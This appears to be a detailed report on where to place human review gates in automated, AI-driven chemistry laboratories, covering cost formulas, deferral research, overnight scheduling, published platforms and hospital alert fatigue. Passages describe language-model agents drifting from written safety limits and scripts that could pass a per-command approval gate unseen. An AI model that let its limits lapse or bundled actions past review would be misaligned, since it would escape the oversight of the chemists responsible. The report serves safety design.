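For these cases, a laboratory needs fixed rules that apply whatever the estimate of p. It could require review for every proposal whose worst credible outcome includes serious injury, hold every new reagent, and forbid unattended work above a set quantity of energetic material. The laboratory can then use the formula to add reviews for the remaining proposals, but should never use it to remove a review that the fixed rules require.

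### Chow's reject option

Computer scientists have studied a similar decision since the 1950s. C. K. Chow asked when a program that classifies things, such as printed characters, should decline to give an answer. In this "reject option", the program passes the case on instead of deciding it. The name can be confusing here, because a chemist who rejects a proposal stops the experiment.

Under Chow's rule, a program declines to answer when the expected cost of its answer exceeds a fixed cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2. The program then answers only when it assigns one of the answers a probability above 80 per cent.

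If the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), the review formula reduces to Chow's rule, and review is worthwhile when pL > c. In the example, this means when p is above 0.05 per cent. Chow's fixed cost does not account for the reviewer's mistakes, which raise the threshold to 0.075 per cent for a good reviewer and 0.30 per cent for a poor one.

A laboratory may find it hard to state L and c in the same units, since one may be an injury and the other an hour of work. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways of setting up the problem. The first uses Chow's fixed cost, the second sets a target for the average risk of the cases the program handles by itself, and the third sets the minimum share of cases it must handle. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the expected risk of each case.

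The second version avoids putting a price on an injury, but it limits only the average risk across runs. If 99 runs carry no risk and one has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the average is only 0.01 per cent. A laboratory that uses such a target also needs a limit on the risk of each run.

The third version suits a laboratory with limited staff. If the chemist can review five of the night's 48 proposals, the software sends the five riskiest. This wastes some effort on nights when few proposals are risky. When more than five may be dangerous, the platform should hold the additional risky ones rather than run them.

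All these rules depend on good risk estimates. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. A laboratory could use a lower threshold for types of reaction where its hazard model has often been wrong.

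### Deferring to a reviewer who has a queue

Chow's fixed cost is also unrealistic when the reviewer is busy, because each new request delays those behind it. In a newer approach called learning to defer, software learns which cases to pass to a person. Most of these methods learn from past cases with known answers and records of expert decisions, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), but a laboratory starting on new chemistry has neither.

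Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied how social media platforms choose which posts to send to human moderators. They point out that a fixed threshold doesn't account for uncertainty in the software's estimates, changes in how much moderators can review, or bias in the training data, which arises because people review only the posts the software sends them.

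Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the best confidence threshold for accepting a language model's answer or sending it to an expert when experts have a queue. Sending an answer to an expert adds a fixed penalty plus the extra waiting it causes, so the best threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting.

To apply the same idea to the flow-chemistry laboratory, suppose each waiting proposal costs $5 per half-hour and the chemist finishes one review every half-hour. A proposal that joins an empty queue adds $5 to the cost of its review. The tenth in line waits five hours and adds $50, which raises the threshold from about 0.08 to 0.14 per cent.

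However, a laboratory should not copy the rule for a full queue in Saketos and colleagues' model, where the system has to accept the language model's answer. That would mean running an unreviewed experiment because the chemist was too busy. The experts are also assumed to be always right, and the tests used mathematics and medical exam questions, where a wrong answer does no physical damage.

Saketos and colleagues also identify a problem that laboratories are likely to share. When the system accepts an answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was correct. A few lucky results can push the model's estimated accuracy too high for one type of case, and the system then stops sending those cases to the experts who could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate until enough expert reviews have come in.

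A good yield from an unreviewed experiment is weak evidence that the run was safe. A laboratory could therefore start with a low threshold for triggering review, and keep sending the chemist a random sample of the proposals that would otherwise run without review.

The period over which a laboratory measures its reviewing capacity also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that balancing people's work over a month is different from balancing it each day. For example, a chemist who can review 100 proposals a month can't review 30 in one night.

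### One night with nobody on duty

Review delays experiments most when no reviewer is available. Suppose the last chemist leaves at 5 p.m. with an experiment running, and the next arrives at 9 a.m. Each experiment takes 20 minutes, and the optimizer proposes another as soon as one finishes. The trigger flags 10 per cent of proposals at random, and the platform stops at the first flagged proposal.

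If t is the length of an experiment, q the share of proposals flagged and n the number of experiments that fit into the night, the expected running time is

t × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) ÷ q

With t = 20 minutes, q = 0.1 and n = 48, the platform runs for about 3.3 hours on average and then stands idle for 12.7. It stops within 2 hours and 20 minutes on more than half of nights, and is still running in the morning on less than 1 per cent.

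The laboratory can reduce the idle time in several ways.

| Arrangement | Running | Idle | Work for the chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first hold | 3.3 h | 12.7 h | One review in the morning |
| Same, but the trigger flags only 2% | 10.3 h | 5.7 h | At most one review in the morning |
| Chemist on call until 11 p.m., answering in 30 minutes | 8.4 h | 7.6 h | One or two calls, then usually one review in the morning |
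| Chemist on call all night, answering in 30 minutes | 14 h | 2 h | About four calls |
| Skip held proposals and run others | 16 h | None | About five reviews in the morning |

Flagging fewer proposals greatly improves the running time, but it is safe only if the trigger has become better at recognising harmless ones. Raising the threshold would improve the calculated running time just as much without making the trigger any better at this.

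Skipping also lets the chemist review the held proposals together. Three of the five may involve the same solvent, so one literature search could be enough for all three. If the proposals have similar conditions, one approval may cover them all. The laboratory could also review some proposals before everyone leaves by using the optimizer to list likely overnight experiments, though the list will change as results come in.

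Many platforms already stand idle at night. During Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign, RoboChem-Flex was busy for only 34 of 128 hours. Most of the idle time came from nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. Excluding that stop, the platform was busy about 41 per cent of the time. A hold wastes little time if the equipment would have been idle anyway, so a laboratory should check its actual schedule before counting 12.7 hours as lost to its approval gate.

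### Calling a chemist at night

Some self-driving laboratories already have people on call for breakdowns. At A-Lab in Berkeley, work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out, and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The student can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

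A remote chemist could answer approval requests through the same system. A camera can show that a rack has jammed, but to judge whether an untested mixture is safe, the chemist has to read heat data and reports of past accidents. Someone who has just woken up may catch fewer hazards, and on an all-night rota the calls would come about every four hours. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at 3 a.m., it is better, by the earlier calculation, to leave the proposal until morning.

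The on-call person also needs a way to intervene. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), operators controlled a robotic arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. They dealt with three staged faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They tended to finish faster when the controls separated some of the rotations from the other movements.

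Controlling the arm remotely could save someone a trip to the laboratory at night, but the studies were small and exploratory. They measured how well people moved the arm, not how quickly they responded to an alert or whether they made good decisions about chemistry. Remote control is more useful for restoring equipment after a fault than for deciding whether a proposed experiment is safe.

### How skipping biases the data

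A platform that skips held proposals can run all night, but it runs only experiments that do not set off the trigger. Without a gate, about five of the 48 overnight experiments would have been outside the validated envelope, whereas skipping reduces that number to zero. The optimizer therefore keeps collecting data about conditions already familiar to the laboratory and gets none from the region where the best result may lie.

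More running time therefore doesn't guarantee faster progress. When Liu and colleagues replayed the Toronto campaign with tight limits, the agent typically found the best sample about 7.5 injections sooner than a random order would have on average, saving nearly two hours of instrument time. A platform that spends the night running whatever needs no approval may lose part of that advantage, and its later experiments may be worth much less than the $200 assumed for V.

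Delay also makes optimizers perform worse when they have to choose new experiments before earlier results arrive, as Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023) note in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*. They built a simulator from 177 real experiments on conductive coatings to compare ways of handling this. Their pending experiments all finish eventually, but a chemist may reject an experiment held for review, so the optimizer may wait overnight for a result that will not arrive.

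While a result is pending, software often uses a made-up value as a placeholder. *Pessimistic asynchronous sampling in high-cost Bayesian optimization* (2024) describes several ways of choosing this value. The choice can affect the whole campaign, as Möller and colleagues found on RAISE, the droplet-measuring platform. They wanted a mixture of ethanol and soap-like surfactant whose droplets met the surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The first version of the software recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, a very bad result.

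One proposal failed because it called for 60 per cent ethanol, more than the platform could prepare. The software recorded the failure as 180 degrees, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20 per cent ethanol. Two later measurements failed at 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best results so far, because a light had shifted slightly. The software also recorded these as 180 degrees, which pushed the optimizer away from a promising region. Möller and colleagues then restarted the campaign using only the valid results, and had the software record failures without giving the optimizer a value.

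A held proposal needs the same treatment, because a poor placeholder result would steer the optimizer away from conditions that require approval. The laboratory can limit the remaining bias by running approved proposals first in the morning and by stopping the platform after a set number of skipped proposals.

Experts can also influence the search without holding it up. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi and Strieth-Kalthoff (2024) collected occasional expert preferences in a separate process while the optimizer kept running. In tests on artificial problems and chemistry datasets, even a few preferences could improve or constrain the search. A chemist could use this method to steer the optimizer towards safer variants. It would not replace approval, because the platform does not wait for feedback before running the next experiment.

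### Pressure to produce results

The people who set the threshold for review often need the results that review delays. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014), a report on safety culture in academic chemistry, describes productivity as a "cultural imperative". Professors have to raise much of their own research funding, and universities often prioritize funding and publications when deciding on promotion, salary and space. According to the report, this puts substantial pressure on people with little or no training in managing a laboratory.

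In a survey described in Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, nearly one-fifth of researchers said that safety rules had reduced their laboratory's productivity. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant, said these researchers were wrong. Experts criticised the survey for being too broad and not using a random sample, so the exact share is unreliable.

Chemistry World's *We lack the data to fully understand the hazards in academic labs* argues that careless behaviour has become normal in academic chemistry, which still accepts that progress may compromise safety. It also says that the field lacks adequate data on how many accidents happen or why. The link between pressure and weaker safety practice is therefore plausible and widely reported, but these sources do not measure the size of the effect, and none covers approval thresholds in self-driving laboratories.

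Under the formula, such pressure could raise the threshold without anyone deciding to take more risk. During the 12.7 idle hours, the platform could have run 38 experiments worth $7,600 in total. If the laboratory adds this to the cost of the review that caused the delay, c rises from $50 to $7,650 and the threshold rises from 0.075 to 9.6 per cent. The platform would then run, without review, an experiment worth $200 that had a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 accident, an expected loss of $5,000.

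The calculation should compare running the proposal with refusing it or skipping it until morning, not only with stopping for the night. Refusing or skipping it costs at most $200 as long as the platform has something else to run. A high waiting cost is therefore a reason to change how the platform handles holds rather than to release riskier experiments.

A laboratory may not notice this mistake for a long time. If it handles ten proposals a week at the original threshold, it will encounter a hazardous one about every two and a half years. The extra results from a higher threshold appear in the first week, and the students who benefit may have graduated before an accident happens. Someone outside the project should therefore approve any increase in the threshold, and the laboratory should record the values of p, L and c used to justify it.

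## Where academic and industrial laboratories place their gates

In published self-driving laboratories, a person reviews the work while the team is still building the platform, before a campaign, before each run, or after the results come in. An early review can cover thousands of experiments at once, but the reviewer has to anticipate them. A later review deals with an actual plan or result, but it may prevent fewer problems.

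### A person checks every plan

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has a person check every plan before its robot runs it. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A user types a description of an experiment, and agents built on language models turn it into a procedure for the Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs samples in arrays of vials. The agents ask the user about unclear details, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials and write out the steps. Another agent checks the steps for mistakes, and a conventional program converts them into the robot's file format.

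AutoLabs has no trigger for novelty, so a plan with a new reagent gets the same review as one the laboratory has run ten times. The user has already chosen the experiment and mainly needs to check that the plan matches it. With an optimizer, which may propose an experiment nobody had in mind, the reviewer may also have to judge whether the experiment is a good idea.

The human check matters here partly because the agents receive the robot's limits as written instructions. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may not always follow them, especially in long conversations or unusual cases. Panapitiya told R&D World that the model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation gets longer. The team therefore divided the work among several agents, each starting from its own instructions.

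### What the AutoLabs tests found

The team tested AutoLabs on five experiments, ranging from eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to a timed synthesis on two plates. They ran each of 20 software configurations 10 times. In these tests, a script answered all the agents' questions with "Please use your best judgment and proceed". In the best configuration, the typical error in the amount of a chemical in a vial was about 3 per cent of the range of amounts in the experiment.

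Some configurations made much larger errors. One experiment used ethylene carbonate as a 1 per cent solution, but the models without a reasoning mode treated it as pure. To fill a vial with 500 microlitres at 1 per cent, the robot should use 500 microlitres of the solution. A plan with this mistake would call for 5 microlitres, making the concentration a hundred times too low. That would only spoil the sample, but treating a pure reagent as a 1 per cent solution would give a hundredfold excess. In another experiment, an agent calculated the wrong amounts because it looked up the concentration of "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia".

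The agents also often omitted a final cooling step to 25 °C when the description did not ask for one, but almost never when it did. A reviewer can easily overlook this sort of error because there is no wrong number to notice.

Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry then used the system. They answered its questions, but the team had told them not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the plans they produced with the system were less accurate than those it produced alone. Panapitiya and colleagues think unclear answers may have misled it. A laboratory that lets whoever is available approve experiments could therefore end up with worse plans if that person also answers the system's questions.

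An engineer who knew the robot well also used the system, with instructions to get the most accurate plan possible. The plans improved in most experiments, but the engineer still missed several errors:

- In the single-plate synthesis, the software left out stirring commands.
- In the two-plate synthesis, it assigned stirring rates and vial caps to the wrong plates.
- In the timed synthesis, it set a stirring rate of zero and added an unnecessary delay.

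Errors like these can be dangerous. If a heat-releasing reaction is not stirred, unreacted material can build up and then react all at once when something mixes it.

Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that experts should supervise the overall design while automatic checks handle procedural details. Their results fit this division of labour but do not test it. The team wrote seven guided checks on matters such as units, delays and plate sizes, but none specifically on stirring rates or caps. A rule that every heated mixture needs a stirring command would be easy to add, and fatigue would not affect it. The evidence about experts also comes from one engineer who helped write the plans. A chemist seeing a finished plan for the first time might catch more or fewer errors.

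All five of the engineer's plans ran in simulation, but the robot physically carried out only two, the calibration samples and a set of battery electrolytes. Both involve mixing chemicals rather than making new ones. The team ranked the experiments by the complexity of the procedure, not by hazard. It rated the electrolyte experiment low to medium, although one of the salts, lithium perchlorate, is an oxidizer that the robot heated to 40 °C in an organic solvent. Battery chemists use such solutions routinely, so a reviewer would probably approve the plan. But a trigger based on hazard classes would have flagged it for review, while one based on complexity would have flagged the timed synthesis.

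AutoLabs shows that software can write plans a person can read and correct before a robot runs them. Panapitiya and colleagues do not report how many plans users rejected at the final check. Their tests measure the plans' accuracy, so they cannot show how well the check prevents dangerous experiments.

### One approval before the campaign

Chemists can also do most of the reviewing before the optimizer starts, as they did in the sonidegib campaign at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They chose the route, reagents and ranges, which set the limits for all 15 experiments.

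Reviewing each experiment separately becomes impractical when there are thousands. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures for producing a protein. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 compositions in two months. It cut the cost of the protein by about 40 per cent compared with an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. If each review took 13 minutes, the time people spent planning each experiment in the catalysis campaign mentioned earlier, reviewing every composition would take about 7,800 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

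The team could still control which reagents the model had access to. When they gave GPT-5 new ones, it tried to fit as many as possible into its mixtures. A chemist who approves ten new reagents one at a time, checking each only against the existing stock, will miss all 45 pairs that the new reagents form with each other. Before approving a list for such a model, a laboratory should assume that everything on it may end up in the same tube, or else limit how many new reagents a mixture may contain. A bad combination of biochemical reagents is more likely to ruin the protein than to start a fire, but the same behaviour would be dangerous with oxidizers and solvents.

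Scientists can also influence all later proposals by changing the model that makes them. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes work by Sargent and colleagues on catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals with electricity. Their equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours. An interface called GAM Changer let the scientists see the curves the model used to evaluate a catalyst and redraw them to fit what they knew about the chemistry. In 5 weeks, they found a record-performing catalyst for making propylene. Conventional methods would have taken an estimated 60 weeks. The time saved reflects the combined benefits of robots, faster testing and the scientists' edits, so it does not show how much the edits contributed.

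A laboratory should not rely on such edits for safety. They change which catalysts look promising, but an optimizer may still test an unpromising one because the result would be informative. Any limit that must never be crossed needs a separate check on the optimizer's proposals.

### Reviewing the question as well as the experiment

Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter argue for human control inside the loop for a reason other than safety. They write that current AI can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot question the framework or redefine the scientific question, so people have to keep doing both. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarizes their perspective article in *Nature Catalysis*.

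Testing a catalyst is often the slowest part of the research, because scientists have to watch how it degrades over a long time. Scheurer and Reuter conclude that the AI should need as few loops as possible, which makes the choice of each experiment especially important. Human review also adds relatively little delay when tests are slow. If a test lasts three weeks, waiting a day for a chemist adds about 5 per cent to the loop. A platform that finishes an experiment every few minutes cannot wait a day for each review.

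They also want the AI to keep working when people change the structure of the loop. An approval gate requires this whenever the reviewer does more than approve or reject an experiment. A chemist might replace a test, add a measurement or remove a variable, and an optimizer designed for a fixed loop could then handle the results incorrectly. Their article is an argument about how to design these systems, not evidence that human control makes catalysis laboratories safer.

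### Testing materials by hand before automation

At Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, chemists made many of the decisions about materials before the robot used them. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that tests how long battery chemicals survive in different solvents. The chemicals react with air, so the team put the measuring equipment in a nitrogen-filled glovebox. With two plate readers, which measure the colour of many small samples at once, the platform could handle 768 samples a week.

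The samples sit in plastic plates designed mainly for biology, where most liquids are water-based. The team therefore tested by hand whether the solvents would damage the plates. Methyl isobutyl ketone, a common paint solvent, attacked polystyrene almost immediately, and ethyl methyl carbonate, one of the most common battery solvents, attacked it within ten days. Cyclic olefin copolymer, a more resistant plastic, turned cloudy within ten minutes of contact with two fluorinated solvents.

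The chemists still chose the second plastic for their first experiments, which used acetonitrile with small amounts of other reagents. Acetonitrile had worked well with the plastic, and they assumed that any damage from the other reagents would be slower than the reactions they were measuring. This is a reasonable way to accept a material, but it depends on the solvent, the amounts and the length of the experiment. If an optimizer later changes any of these, the platform should hold the proposal. A list with only the entry "cyclic olefin copolymer: approved" would omit these conditions.

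Chemists may also change a reagent to suit a measuring instrument. The team tried gas chromatography, which separates the components of a sample in a long, narrow column, but salts from the reaction could have clogged the column. They switched to an oxidizer whose products the instrument could handle. An oxidizer introduced for this reason still needs the same hazard check as a reagent that the optimizer proposes.

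Each well in Robertson and colleagues' plates holds only about a tenth of a millilitre, which limits the damage from a single reaction but does not prevent mechanical accidents. The robot was once slightly misaligned with the narrow wells and picked up a whole plate by mistake. A chemist reviewing the recipe would have had no reason to expect this.

### Industrial review and the Model Hardware Standard

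In the Dow and Lilly cases described earlier, chemists could consult a safety specialist, but the researcher at Dow first had to recognise a reason to ask. A self-driving laboratory needs software that sends the request automatically, as Lilly's electronic notebook could.

Companies are now connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment more directly. In August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices. Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such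 limits.

These limits and approval gates address different problems, because a robot arm can move at a permitted speed while adding the wrong reagent. If the system enforces a limit whatever the agent requests, it offers stronger protection than AutoLabs' written instructions, which a language model may stop following, but somebody still has to choose the right value. Users can write the information about a device themselves or let an AI agent interview them about it. A laboratory should have a qualified person approve the resulting file, because an error in it would affect every later experiment on that device.

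Anthropic mentions no approval step for experiments in its announcement, which describes agents that can adjust settings during a run and, in some cases, recover from hardware errors without help. An agent can also combine many commands into a program. In one test, Claude worked out by trial and error how to align a laser, then wrote a script that did the whole job with one command. If a gate covered only individual commands, the chemist would see one harmless-looking line, so the chemist would need to approve the script itself and the range of values it may use.

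Anthropic says Claude still needs expert oversight because its understanding of physical space is limited. Researchers at the pharmaceutical company Genentech used the standard to automate a routine test for protein concentration. When samples foamed and caused errors, Claude treated the errors as software bugs, and the researchers had to explain that the problem was physical. Foam is more serious in a chemical reactor than in a protein test, because it can mean that a reaction is producing gas, and it may block a vent.

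An agent that misdiagnoses a fault may also fail to detect that it needs help. Laboratories can reduce this risk with triggers that do not depend on the agent's explanation, such as a limit on failed attempts. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help, which suggests that such a trigger might rarely fire. Retries are riskier in chemistry than in laser adjustment, however, because repeating a chemical addition could double the dose.

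The Next Web also notes that the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. An outside body will then have to assess some of these functions. That may help a laboratory trust the device that enforces a temperature limit, but the laboratory will still have to decide which reactions to run below that limit.

### AutoDNA and the dispute over oversight

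AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan and run experiments with DNA. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described it as a preprint, and a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) recounts the disagreement that followed, in which the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people set up the operation and then cannot keep track of it. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he said.

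Haibo Chen, one of the laboratory's creators, replied that it would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments. His answer suggests that he agrees with Lucks that a working laboratory needs human control. It also suggests that the published demonstrations did not yet have all the human control needed.

AutoDNA checks the instrument code in a simulation before running it. According to Turner, this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. It would not assess whether the experiment should happen at all. James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the work, distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. *The convergent laboratory* describes another automated platform, ASAP, which simulates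 experiments in advance and also checks them for hazards. The result of that check depends on which hazards the simulation includes.

AutoDNA relied on people to build the laboratory, prepare the reagents, refill supplies and deal with some equipment failures. Refilling can act as an informal gate, since a robot cannot use a new reagent until somebody has loaded it. But the person who loads it may know nothing about the planned experiment, and the software can then combine the reagent with anything else on the platform without further approval.

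The Shanghai dispute is mainly about biological misuse, which requires different screening from accidental chemical reactions, but both require a decision before the run. A-Lab in Berkeley is an example of people examining the work only afterwards. In 2023 its scientists reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that they later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A correction can repair the scientific record, but it would come too late to prevent an accident.

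### The platforms side by side

| Platform | What people reviewed | Who decided | When | What one decision covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLabs, PNNL | Every plan | The user | Before the run | One plan |
| Sonidegib platform, MIT | The route and the search space | The project's chemists | Before the campaign | All experiments within the chosen ranges |
| Measurement campaign, Toronto | The objective and limits | A researcher | Before the campaign | A set number of injections |
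| RoboChem-Flex | The positions of the vials | A technician on site | Before any chemistry | The current layout |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Access to new reagents | The project team | Before the model could use them | Any mixture the model designed with them |
| Air-free platform, Argonne | Solvents and plastic plates | The project's chemists | Before automation | Experiments under similar conditions |

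Only AutoLabs reviewed each plan, and it worked from a person's description. The projects in which software chose many experiments relied on limits that people set beforehand. Such limits are less protective than reviewing each plan if the software can reach conditions that nobody considered, but they let the platform work without waiting for a person.

In most rows, the people who approved the work also wanted its results. They knew the chemistry well, which is an advantage, but none of these arrangements tests whether an independent reviewer would have decided differently.

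The laboratories also publish little about how often people reject proposals. Liu and colleagues counted 12 refused or deferred requests in Toronto, but software made those decisions, mostly for routine reasons. To evaluate a human gate, a laboratory would have to publish how many proposals the gate held, how many the reviewer approved, changed or rejected, and what happened in the approved runs. It would also need to send some proposals with known hazards through the gate, as in a test of the trigger.

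### Where the numbers come from

AutoLabs needs no numerical threshold for review, because a person checks every plan. *Safe-SDL* sends novel situations to a person but gives no cut-off for novelty, and Anthropic gives no value at which a person must take over. Most numbers that laboratories publish are limits on quantity, temperature or the number of runs. None are probabilities of an accident, and the laboratories do not explain them by comparing the cost of a review with the expected loss.

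Some limits come from older safety rules, which often describe a situation instead of giving a number. Caltech, for example, bans leaving a first-time scale-up unattended. Software can apply this rule by comparing each batch with the largest so far, but someone has to decide whether an extra 10 per cent counts as a scale-up.

Experts can set very different limits for the same hazard. After the explosion at Texas Tech, a safety board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams and the professors chose 50. Both figures could be reasonable, since a laboratory may accept less risk than an outside board would allow. The laboratory should record its reasons with the number, because anyone who wants to change the limit later will need to know them.

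Equipment limits are convenient because the manufacturer has usually supplied them. They can be far too generous for a particular reaction. In the flow-reactor example, the mixture begins to decompose at 180 °C, and each mole per litre of starting material adds about 83 K to the temperature rise if the cooling fails. The worst case therefore stays below the decomposition point only if

T + 83C < 180

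where T is the reactor temperature in °C and C is the concentration in moles per litre. A laboratory can use this inequality as a trigger and review every proposal that does not satisfy it.

Chemists would normally add a safety margin, because decomposition can begin slowly below the temperature at which an instrument detects it. With a margin of 50 K, the 180 in the formula becomes 130. The table compares the highest temperature the platform could use without review under each rule, assuming a heater with a maximum of 150 °C.

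| Concentration | Heater limit only | Heat calculation | Heat calculation with 50 K margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 M | 150 °C | 138 °C | 88 °C |
| 1.25 M | 150 °C | 76 °C | 26 °C |
| 2 M | 150 °C | 13 °C | −37 °C |

At 2 M, the heater could be set 137 °C above the limit from the heat calculation. Of the four pairings of temperature and concentration that the laboratory has already run, three would need review with the margin, compared with one without it.

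Calorimetry measures the heat of reaction and the decomposition temperature, but a person chooses the 50 K margin. If a laboratory publishes such a threshold, it should give the measurements and the margin separately. Another laboratory with the same mixture could then reuse the measurements and choose a margin that suits its own cooling system, batch size and supervision.

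## Alert fatigue: when too many proposals are sent for review

A wide safety margin, like the 50 K one in the flow-reactor example, gives the chemist more proposals to review. If most of them turn out to be harmless, the chemist may pay less attention to later ones, which is called alert fatigue, and miss a dangerous one.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposals are hazardous, and that the trigger flags 90 per cent of hazardous proposals (its sensitivity) and lets 90 per cent of safe ones through (its specificity). On average it will flag 4.5 of the 5 hazardous proposals and 99.5 of the 995 safe ones, or 104 in all. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged proposals that are hazardous, is then 4.5 ÷ 104, or about 4 per cent.

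If p is the share of all proposals that are hazardous, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flagged proposals that are unsafe only from 4.3 to 4.8 per cent. Raising specificity to 99 per cent instead would increase that share to 31 per cent, because nearly all the flags come from the large number of safe proposals.

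At 20 minutes per experiment, 1,000 proposals take about two weeks, so the chemist gets seven or eight flags a day. The chance that 30 flags in a row are all false alarms is roughly one in four.

The laboratory can flag fewer proposals by raising the score at which the trigger holds them, but it will then miss more hazards. The table assumes that the scores of safe and hazardous proposals form two bell curves of equal width.

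| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 | Hazards not flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 70% | 303 | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| Medium | 90% | 90% | 104 | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| High | 70% | 98% | 23 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Very high | 50% | 99.5% | 7 | 2.5 | 33% |

A chemist who catches 80 per cent of the hazards they review will stop 3.6 hazards with the medium cut-off and 2.8 with the high one. But the medium cut-off sends the chemist 104 requests instead of 23. If the extra reading lowers their catch rate below about 62 per cent, they will stop more hazards with the high cut-off. The best cut-off therefore depends on how quickly attention declines as the number of requests grows.

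### Drug alerts in hospitals

None of the self-driving laboratories described so far has published figures on alert fatigue, but hospitals have. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. The rates have stayed high since. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts.

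*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that includes the full review, reports that doctors overrode only about a quarter of the alerts for serious overdoses. In one study, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 per cent over five years. However, the review found no clear link across studies between the number of alerts per order and the share that doctors overrode, possibly because there were few studies to compare.

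In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether workload and repeated alerts were linked to clinicians accepting fewer alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference.

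They also checked whether clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in responses and then a decline, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

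If chemists behave like these clinicians, a laboratory should worry more about repeated flags, and many flags arriving together, than about the chemist's overall workload. Holding all the night's proposals until morning could then worsen alert fatigue. But the study was observational, so other differences in the clinicians' patients or habits may explain part of the result.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent narrative review, describes a British study of nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses assessed their own vigilance, and part of the study collected data at only one point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the differences.

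### When an override is the right decision

That review counts a high override rate as part of alert fatigue. Another recent review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, disagrees, because clinicians may override duplicate alerts or alerts that do not apply to the patient.

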